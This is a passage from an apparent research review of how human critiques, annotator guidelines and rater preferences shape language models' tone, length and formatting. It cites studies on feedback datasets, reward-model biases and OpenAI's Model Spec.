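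*GOODPOINT*, by Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), trained critic models on public peer reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate comments, keeping close to the original wording but leaving out pure praise. It also labeled a comment successful if the authors' replies showed that they had accepted it and promised to act on it. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the successful comments, then used DPO to make it favor successful comments over unsuccessful or deliberately damaged ones.

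Reviewers made 5.66 comments per paper on average, while Qwen3-8B made 20.85 before training. Fine-tuning reduced the model's average to 4.15, and DPO raised it to 5.71. Because the starting model and the prompt stayed the same, this is the clearest sign among these projects that a model trained on people's critiques picks up a measurable habit. But how the researchers grouped the comments probably mattered too. Each fine-tuning example held only one reviewer's successful comments, while the DPO examples pooled comments from all of a paper's reviewers. This could explain why the model first made fewer comments than a typical reviewer and then more.

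The model also moved toward the reviewers' judgment. Before training, 6.9% of its comments matched a successful point that several reviewers had made about the same paper. Fine-tuning doubled this to 13.8%, but it was only 9.3% after DPO. The DPO model did better on the quality that the researchers wanted. An automated evaluator expected authors to accept and act on 14.7% of its comments, up from 9.2% before DPO.

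*GOODPOINT* came close to testing tone alone. For some of the damaged comments, GPT-5 mini kept the criticism but replaced constructive, hedged language with blunt or dismissive phrasing. An automated judge gave these rewrites 2.88 out of 3 for preserving the comments' other qualities. DPO always used the original as the preferred version, so these pairs should have pushed the model toward politeness and hedging. But the researchers mixed them with pairs that differed in accuracy, specificity and other qualities, and did not train a second model on the blunt versions for comparison.

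A model can also learn to write useful critiques without imitating anyone's. For *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a critic on scores for whether a comment was specific to the story, addressed its biggest problem and would improve it. The scores came from reward models trained on human ratings of 1,920 model-written comments. Human and automated judges preferred the critic's comments to those of strong untrained models. People had also rated whether the comments gave appropriate encouragement, but the team left those ratings out of the reward. If the critic turned out cold, that omission would be a more likely cause than any feedback writer's tone.

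### How people's comments differ from a model's

To tell what a model has learned from human critiques, we need to know how they differ from what a model would write anyway. In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) hired 14 American writing instructors trained in giving feedback to comment on 69 essays by twelfth-grade students. Four models commented on the same essays under matching instructions. The study compared the comments but did not train a model on them.

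| Measure | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 37.9 | 87.1 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| First-person pronouns per 100 words | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Second-person pronouns per 100 words | 5.19 | 3.75 |
| Questions per 100 words | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The instructors sounded more like people talking to a student than the models did. They were almost the only ones to use "I" and "we", and they asked more questions. Some of the differences look smaller per comment, because the models wrote so much more. Instructors asked roughly one question every three comments, and the models asked one every five. A typical model comment contained about three second-person pronouns, compared with two in a typical instructor's.

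The models also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's comments contained 0.62 questions per 100 words, not far below the instructors' rate, but were the longest of all, at about 101 words. Llama 3.3's comments were the shortest, at 63 words, and rarely addressed the student as "you". Because there is no single machine style to compare with a human one, researchers would have to measure the same model's rate of questions before and after training to tell whether human critiques had raised it.

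Two other instructors rated 105 of the comments without knowing who had written them. On comments about particular sentences, the models scored higher on every quality except tone, where instructors led by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. On overall comments about an essay, instructors led in tone by 0.75 points. Comment length seemed to explain much of the models' advantage on the other qualities. Their lead in specificity, for example, shrank from 1.85 points to 0.45 once Liu and colleagues adjusted for length. The ratings are less reliable than the measured differences in wording, because they covered only five essays and the two raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of about 0.36.

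Training on comments like the instructors' could therefore make a model's critiques shorter, plainer and more conversational, though not necessarily its ordinary answers.

### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model that predicts human-written text well may have learned the task, or it may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three language-understanding datasets, for which crowdworkers wrote questions and sentences, not critiques. A few workers often write most of such a dataset, so a model has many chances to learn their habits.

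Labeling each example with its writer improved the models' scores on the task. The models could also often identify which of the most prolific workers had written an example.

Geva and colleagues tested models on examples by writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Researchers normally split a dataset at random, so the same people write both the training and test examples. The models often scored lower with new writers than they did after a random split. Suppose a model scores 80% after a random split and 72% when the writers are new. Part of the eight-point gap probably comes from the model having learned the familiar writers' habits, such as a way of phrasing the correct answer. But the new writers may also have covered different topics or written harder questions, so the gap doesn't measure style alone.

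The same design would work well for critiques. Researchers could train a critic on feedback from some writers and test how well it predicts critiques by other people. If it did much better at predicting the writers it was trained on, for similar answers, it would have learned something specific to them. No recent study seems to have repeated this test on the critiques that developers use to train language models. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of each HelpSteer3 dataset for validation but don't describe a split by writer. The average person wrote a few dozen critiques, so most writers in the validation set probably also appear in the training set.

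Models should be more likely to learn the habits of particular writers in smaller projects. With 31 annotators, as in the summarization work of Scheurer and colleagues, one prolific writer can supply a noticeable share of the critiques. HelpSteer3's thousands of writers reduce the influence of any one person's habits, but not of habits that everyone shares, such as the fixed opening. A test with new writers wouldn't detect that habit, because they would have followed the same template.

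### When people use AI to write the feedback

All these comparisons assume that people wrote the human critiques themselves. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Their work includes rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers, and some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said people used AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors who spoke to Cox, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

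An internal document also barred people who check other contractors' work from using AI in their own comments, including Grammarly and AI translation. To spot AI use in the work they checked, it told them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to use AI detectors, which it called unreliable. The signs include repeated words, very fast work and heavy use of em dashes. These checks could change how contractors write feedback, since those who naturally use many dashes have a reason to stop. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's critique and roughens it up may still escape notice.

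Cox's sources gave no rate for how often contractors used AI, so we don't know how much of OpenAI's feedback it affects. But even a modest share could distort a study of human style. If a fifth of the instructors' comments in *FOXGLOVE* had come from models like the ones tested, the instructors' average would have risen from about 38 words to 48, and researchers would have underestimated the gap between people and models. A model trained on the comments would also have learned partly from another model, although the dataset was labeled "human".

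AI use can hide differences between groups of people or create them. Suppose physicians' critiques are d words longer than crowdworkers' when everyone writes their own. If a share s of each group's critiques comes from the same chatbot, the difference researchers observe becomes

(1 − s) · d

If d is 20 words and s is 0.2, researchers would see a difference of only 16 words. If only the crowdworkers used the chatbot, the physicians' lead could shrink much more or even reverse, because chatbots tend to write long critiques. Researchers might then attribute the chatbot's wordiness to the crowdworkers.

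HelpSteer3's annotators were also forbidden to use language models, and the companies that supplied them took steps to enforce the ban. But annotators had to write in English even when they critiqued answers in one of 13 other languages, which may have tempted some to use an AI translator. Their critiques could then have expressed their own judgments, but mostly in the translator's words. A ban on AI is therefore weak evidence that a dataset preserves human wording, unless researchers also watched people write or checked their drafts.

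## How much do written instructions and principles decide?

A habit that thousands of feedback writers share may come from the researchers who instructed them. HelpSteer3's feedback writers all opened with the same sentence because the guideline required it. Instructions can also spread habits unintentionally and change which answers raters choose. A model's character might then reflect the few people who wrote the guideline, even though thousands of others supplied the feedback.

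### Habits that start in the examples

Instructions for annotators usually include a few examples of good work. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) checked whether people copy these examples, using 14 datasets that predate chat assistants. Crowdworkers had written the questions in these datasets to test how well models understood language.

For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the sample questions, then searched for it in the questions the crowdworkers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 61% of the workers' questions. One task, about how long events last, came with three samples, all of which used the phrase "how long". Nearly 88% of the workers' questions used it too. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples.

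"How long" might simply be the natural way to ask about duration. To test this, the team had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions in the instructions.

| Task | Pattern | Without samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long an event lasts | "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Who or what a passage refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

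The first pattern was partly natural, but the samples added 30 percentage points to it and 24 to the second. The test was small and used students rather than crowdworkers, but only the instructions changed, so it is good evidence that samples cause some of the repetition.

Parmar and colleagues also trained models on only the questions that contained the pattern. On the six tasks they gave to both a smaller and a larger version of the T5 model, the smaller one scored about 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 4.5 points lower. Training on all the questions reduced these gaps to about 5.2 and 1.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may be because the questions without the pattern were harder. The scores show that models came to rely on the researchers' phrasing. They don't show that models would adopt it themselves, because most of these models answered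 questions rather than writing them.

None of the datasets contained critiques, but sample critiques could plausibly have the same effect. If all five samples in a guideline start with praise, many writers will probably start that way too. Testing the model on new writers wouldn't reveal the habit, just as it wouldn't reveal HelpSteer3's fixed opening.

### Imposing one view or inviting many

Guidelines also influence judgment, and some are written to do so. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In a prescriptive guideline, researchers write down one view and ask annotators to apply it even if they disagree. A descriptive guideline is used to collect annotators' own opinions, as in a survey.

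The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
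| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappas imply that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement in the first and third groups, so their members barely did better than chance. A short definition of hate speech produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement, presumably without changing what anyone in the group believed about hate speech.

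The study collected labels rather than critiques, and it did not train a model. But a model trained on the second group's labels would mostly learn the view in the guideline. Replacing those 20 annotators with 20 others would probably change little, while rewriting the guideline could change a lot. With the first group's labels, the choice of annotators would probably matter more than the guideline.

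Developers of chat assistants have used both approaches. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic let the crowdworkers who produced its early preference data largely follow their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI was more prescriptive with InstructGPT. It chose labelers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, and its instructions settled some conflicts in advance. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore rank an obliging but harmful answer highly in training and poorly in evaluation because the researchers' instructions had changed, even if the labeler's own values had not.

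Even outsiders who have read the guideline usually can't tell which of the annotators' choices it determined. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which part of a guideline they applied to which item. An annotator who picks the shorter of two answers may be following a rule about length or may just be tired of reading.

### Newer tests on choices between answers

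Two recent projects changed the instructions and kept the rest of the task largely the same. In the first, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people chose between two short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants could judge a path by the points the vehicle collected or by how good its decisions were. The two can conflict because the vehicle can pick up coins while heading away from the goal.

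Teaching some participants one of these rules, with a worked example and practice, strongly shifted their choices toward it. Rewording the question had much less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly toward the points rule. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so a small effect would be easy to miss. In a larger test, with about 40 people per group, displaying a score beside each path shifted choices toward that score, although nobody told participants to use it.

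Training didn't always carry over to new material. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged paths in another, the points rule still affected their choices but the decision rule did not. The researchers suspect that the decision rule, which was harder, tired people out. If so, a long guideline may influence annotators less than its writers expect when they face a difficult prompt late in a shift.

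People trained in the points rule followed it more closely, but reward models trained on their choices were worse than those trained on the choices of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is a technical problem with learning rewards from that rule. The study is good evidence that instructions can change people's choices, but it used a grid game, so it can't show how much instructions affect a preference for warm or cautious answers.

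In the second project, *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model as the rater. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama six versions of the rating instructions, then used its ratings to train six copies of a smaller model with DPO, keeping the prompts and the number of answer pairs the same.

| Instructions to the rating model | Average benchmark score after training |
|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 |
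| Compare two answers | 41.47 |
| Compare two, with a general guideline | 41.30 |
| Compare two and explain | 41.75 |
| Compare two and explain, with a general guideline | 41.23 |
| Compare two and explain, with a detailed guideline | 40.33 |

Before this training, the small model scored 34.03, so all six versions helped a lot. General guidelines made almost no difference. Switching from a general guideline to a detailed one lowered the score by 0.9 points, which He and colleagues attribute to checklists narrowing the rater's judgment. A gap that small might also come from ordinary variation between training runs. A model wrote the detailed guidelines, so we can't tell from this result how well a careful researcher's guideline would do.

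This design comes close to testing whether instructions have a lasting effect on a model, but He and colleagues measured benchmark averages, which mostly reflect ability. Two of the trained models could have nearly equal scores even if one were much chattier. The researchers could also measure the length and tone of the six models' answers with little extra work.

Researchers also influence feedback after they collect it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters may have differed from the rest in their opinions as well as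 their consistency, so a filter meant to remove noise could also remove a point of view. A developer who applies such a filter can change what the model learns even if the guidelines and the raters' opinions stay the same.

Even careful instructions leave some cases open. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models, found that trained annotators following a structured protocol still could not confidently choose between some answers. When the data contained conflicting preferences, the reward models tended to pick up superficial cues such as formatting. An unclear guideline could therefore give a model a formatting habit that neither the researchers nor the raters wanted.

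### How much room raters have

Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for raters' freedom to decide which answer is better, and they propose ways to measure it. They borrow the idea from law, where judges must decide what to do when legal principles conflict or don't cover a case.

Of the two answers about rice, A is better under the principle "give the number first", but B is better under "include safety advice" because it mentions cooling. The principles conflict, so the rater has to decide which matters more. If A also mentioned cooling, it might be at least as good under both principles and better under one, which counts as consensus and leaves no room for discretion. A principle like "avoid racism" doesn't favor either answer, so if it were the only principle, the rater could choose on any basis.

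Where principles agree, Buyl and colleagues measure how often a rater picks the other answer, and call this arbitrariness. Where two principles conflict, they count how often the rater sides with each. They then give every principle c a weight w, chosen so that the following formula fits the counts as closely as possible:

P(rater sides with c over c′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w(c) − w(c′))))

This applies the Bradley-Terry formula to principles instead of answers. If "include safety advice" has a weight one point higher than "give the number first", the rater should choose B, the answer with safety advice, in about 73% of cases where the two principles conflict.

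The researchers applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early preference data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair was better under each of 21 principles from another project, Collective Constitutional AI. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human raters preferred the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the raters most often favored those that reject conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

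"Arbitrary" seems too harsh a word for these raters' choices. They weren't working from the 21 principles, and Anthropic's raters largely followed their own intuitions. Some may have had good reasons that weren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. As a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that doesn't rule out mistakes, because the consensus consisted of its own verdicts. The 28.9% is better read as the share of choices that these principles, as GPT-4o applied them, don't explain.

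Buyl and colleagues then trained reward models on the human choices and used them to train chat models with RLHF. The table shows the percentage of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. Identical rankings would give 0%, and a random ranking would give about 50%.

| Model | Anthropic data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
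| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The chat models moved only slightly closer to those priorities, and the increases are within the margin of error, so taken at face value, the results don't show that the raters' judgment carried over to the chat models.

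But Buyl and colleagues measured the chat models' priorities by having them choose between two answers, whereas RLHF had trained them to write answers. A model could learn to write what the raters liked and still be a poor judge of other people's answers. Llama probably was a poor judge, since it went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time on Anthropic's data, which is worse than chance. The results cast doubt on using these models as raters, but they provide little evidence about whether the human raters influenced the models' own answers.

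### A recent guide for ChatGPT's reviewers

OpenAI has contractors review ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for this work. Contractors read a prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

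If ChatGPT's answers are warm, we can't conclude that its reviewers are warm people. OpenAI asked them to reward warmth, and a brusque reviewer who follows the guide would do so too. We also can't infer the reviewers' personalities from a drop in flattery.

The reviewers still decide how much warmth is appropriate. Suppose an answer about rice starts with "Great question! It's so smart of you to check." One reviewer might consider this warm, while another might mark it down as flattery. The sentence quoted from the guide doesn't settle which is right, though other parts of the guide might. The reviewers could therefore determine how warm the model is, even if OpenAI decided that it should be warm. The summarizing step gives them further influence, because they decide what the user meant before judging the answers.

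Cox describes how people produce the feedback but not how OpenAI trains on it. If OpenAI uses only the ratings, the reviewers' preferences can affect ChatGPT but the wording of their critiques can't. There is also no comparison with a model trained under different instructions, so the documents are evidence of what OpenAI wanted but not of how well the instructions worked.

### When a model applies the principles

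Researchers can hand the critic's job to a model. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, people write a list of principles, and a model applies them in two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, critiques its answer under one principle from the list, and revises it. Training uses the revisions.
2. A model compares two answers under one principle. Its choices take the place of human preference data in reinforcement learning.

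Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle at a time rather than checking all of them. This gives the people who write the list a less obvious kind of influence, through how often they repeat a concern. If every principle is equally likely to come up, a concern that appears in three principles will get three times as many critiques as a concern that appears in one. The model also never has to weigh two conflicting principles against each other in a single critique. Training resolves conflicts over many examples instead, and the developers may not know in advance which principle will have more influence.

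When a model revises an answer to follow a written principle, both the principle and the model shape the result. Suppose the principle is "Choose the answer that best protects the user's health", and the answer, to a question about storing food, is "Three to four days in a sealed container". The model notes that the answer doesn't mention cooling. Its revision adds that advice, but also an apology, a bulleted list and a suggestion to see a doctor about any symptoms. The principle accounts for the advice on cooling and, if read broadly, might account for the suggestion to see a doctor. The apology and the bullets come from the model, and so indirectly from its training.

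Applying the same principle with a different critic could help separate the principle's influence from the critic's. If the apologies disappear, they came from the first critic, but if they remain, the principle may encourage them or the two critics may share the habit, as models with similar training often do.

#### Scores and critiques from GPT-4

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of what each score meant. Separately, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a tutor and write a critique of each answer with detailed suggestions for improving it.

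Hedging was partly built into the scoring. Under honesty, a model was supposed to recognize what it didn't know and express uncertainty, and GPT-4 judged whether the uncertainty in an answer matched its accuracy. If a model trained on these scores hedges when it is unsure, the researchers' definition of honesty is a likely source. None of the four headings mentions warmth or formality, so if the model also became more formal, GPT-4's taste would be a more likely explanation, although the score descriptions could have encouraged formality indirectly.

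The critiques averaged 143 tokens, compared with 67 for the human critiques in the *Shepherd* project. Some of that length probably came from the instruction to give detailed suggestions, and some from GPT-4's usual wordiness. The wording was unlikely to influence a chat model, because Cui and colleagues trained only a critic model on the text of the critiques. They trained their chat model with a reward model, which had learned from the scores and some human preference data.

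Researchers compared two sets of instructions for GPT-4. They trained one reward model on four separate scores that GPT-4 gave each answer, and another on a single overall score that it gave when writing a critique. The first model predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time on average across four datasets, and the second 69.9%. On one dataset, the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. GPT-4 was the annotator in both cases, so the way researchers set up its task affected what the reward model learned. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written criteria, though, because GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt at once when it gave separate scores, but only one answer at a time when it gave an overall score.

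Cui and colleagues recommend rating several answers together, while He and colleagues got their best results by scoring them one at a time. The two teams used different rating models and tests, so both could be right about their own setups. Still, the disagreement suggests that researchers can't yet predict very well what changing a rater's instructions will do.

#### Fewer written rules about style

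OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI made a warm, empathetic and helpful manner the default and included guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points or short pieces of code.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for models: serving what people really intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

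After a rule about style is removed from the Spec, a model still has to open its answers somehow and either use bullet points or not. Reviewers, OpenAI's critic models or habits left over from earlier training may then determine the style, as may OpenAI's researchers through documents that the public doesn't see. In September, the reviewers' guide included a line calling for warmth, and OpenAI could keep that line whatever the public Spec contains. A shorter public Spec therefore makes a model's style harder for outsiders to trace, but it doesn't necessarily give reviewers more control over it.

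The change in practice may also be modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practical effect. His main new criticism is that many of the examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. If people and models learn as much from examples as Parmar and colleagues' results suggest, this weakness could matter more than the wording of the five values.

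OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report on the update. Comparing ChatGPT's style before and after October would therefore be a poor test of the document's influence. New training methods could change the model's tone even if every style rule in the Spec stayed the same.

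## Which tone, length and vocabulary do raters reward?

When a guideline doesn't specify how an answer should sound, raters decide by picking the answers they prefer. Researchers can look for these tastes in preference data by checking which traits the winning answers tend to share. Nearly all of this research covers choices between answers, so we can learn little from it about the wording of critiques. Only some of it involved training a model.

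### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used RLHF to train a small Llama model on three datasets. Only WebGPT used raters' choices. One of the others used upvotes on Stack Exchange, and the other used automatically generated labels. The WebGPT raters compared long answers to general questions and picked the longer one 55.7% of the time. RLHF increased the average length of the model's answers to such questions from 100 tokens to 230.

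To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If the model had improved in other ways, its new answers should have scored higher than old answers of the same length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but the rise within groups was 0.02, or about 2% of the total. That figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the within-group share was 15%. On the Stack Exchange questions, it was about half.

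Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. The answers trained for length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have changed something else too. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model filled the extra space with description.

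The reward model favored length more strongly than the raters did, whose preference for it was modest. Among answers to the same WebGPT prompt, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions nearly always favored the longer answer. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests the reward model had learned little besides length. Balancing worked much better on the Stack Exchange questions, where the trained model's answers became shorter (148 tokens instead of 257) and automated judges preferred them 57% of the time.

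Newer reward models still have this problem, though length is no longer their worst bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, such as wordiness or jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote each result without the exaggeration, so that both versions were rewrites. The researchers tested four reward models and three commercial models on these pairs, and three people also judged each pair. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time.

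People liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one had structure. This slight preference for jargon may have led the reward models to favor it far more than people do. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected answer reduced overall disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

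A model's wordiness or jargon is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked either. Still, the people who judged the rewritten pairs hadn't supplied the training data, and the rewrites were extreme. One changed "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Someone who often picks the more technical of two ordinary answers might well reject that. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained only reward models, so they didn't measure how much of the preference for wordiness and jargon would carry over to a chat model.

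### Finding tastes that nobody listed in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five traits beforehand, which means they could have missed others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the traits in the data:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other represents how the two answers differ.
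2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four of them per pair. This limit pushes each feature to stand for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer having emojis and the other not.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase. Another model uses only that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't match it.
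4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning.

The regression has the form

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Without ℓ, a trait that often comes with length, such as having many headings, would get credit for the length as well. With it, β estimates how much headings matter when two answers are equally long.

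Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is answer A's average chance of winning when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when answer B has more. If the effect is 19 points and nothing else differs, the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time, rather than 69%.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance. In one dataset, some raters also explained their choices in writing. A model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. This is one of the few checks that connect choices with written comments, though the high random rate suggests that many explanations were vague.

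The table shows some of the effects, all with length held constant. PRISM is a collection of conversations on contentious topics, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters judged by their own opinions.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
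|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| LMArena | Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

Raters in almost every dataset favored structured formatting and direct, relevant answers. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and they sometimes conflicted. Individual raters also disagreed in ways the figures don't show. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, but a model trained on everyone's choices would learn to use lists.

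### Raters, prompts and answers

The table might seem to show that Reddit users are casual people and PRISM's raters are formal. But preference data depends on more than the raters. Movva and colleagues write the probability of any record as

P(prompt) × P(answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and answers)

and only the last part describes how people choose. Even that part depends on the prompt. PRISM's organizers encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where many would want a neutral tone. The same person might enjoy slang in a Reddit thread about a bad haircut.

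Raters can reveal a preference for a trait, such as formality, only if the answers they compare differ in it. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values, but produced the answers differently. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers varied in tone, style and willingness to discuss the subject. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these varied more in subject matter. Its data can show whether people prefer luxury or budget travel tips, but are less useful for learning which tone they prefer.

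Raters' choices can also give a false impression of their opinions. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Raters probably rejected these answers because they brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize the subject even when a user asks about it.

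To compare datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues had a model label the same traits in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. An informal, expressive tone helped answers on LMArena but hurt them in PRISM more than any other trait did. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in Anthropic's early preference data. Because the traits were the same, these differences can't be explained by features meaning different things in different datasets. The prompts and answers still differed, however, so isolating the effect of the raters would require giving two groups the same pairs.

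Whatever the cause of this conflict, a developer who mixes these datasets could end up rewarding a model for jokes with data from one source and penalizing it for them with data from another. Standard RLHF has no way to represent the setting in which each judgment made sense. Movva and colleagues analyzed existing choices and trained some reward models, but they did not train a chat model to see which tone it would adopt. They also caution that their features may not have caused the raters' choices.

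### Measuring the strength of a preference

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start with a list of traits that researchers and users have noticed in chat models. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which one shows a trait more, or that there is no difference. The researchers then compare its verdicts with the raters' choices and calculate

strength = κ × relevance

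where κ is Cohen's kappa and relevance is the share of pairs with a clear verdict. Suppose Gemini finds that 500 of 1,000 pairs differ in formatting, and raters chose the more formatted answer in 335 of those. That is 67% agreement. Chance agreement is 50% because the order of the answers is random, so κ is (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.34. Relevance is 0.5, which makes the strength 0.17. A shortcut gives the same result: subtract the disagreements from the agreements and divide by all pairs, or (335 − 165) / 1,000.

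In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in 2024, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness (as judged by Gemini) 0.11, and concision −0.09. None of these values is large. If every pair had differed in formatting, a strength of 0.17 would mean that voters chose the more structured answer 58.5% of the time.

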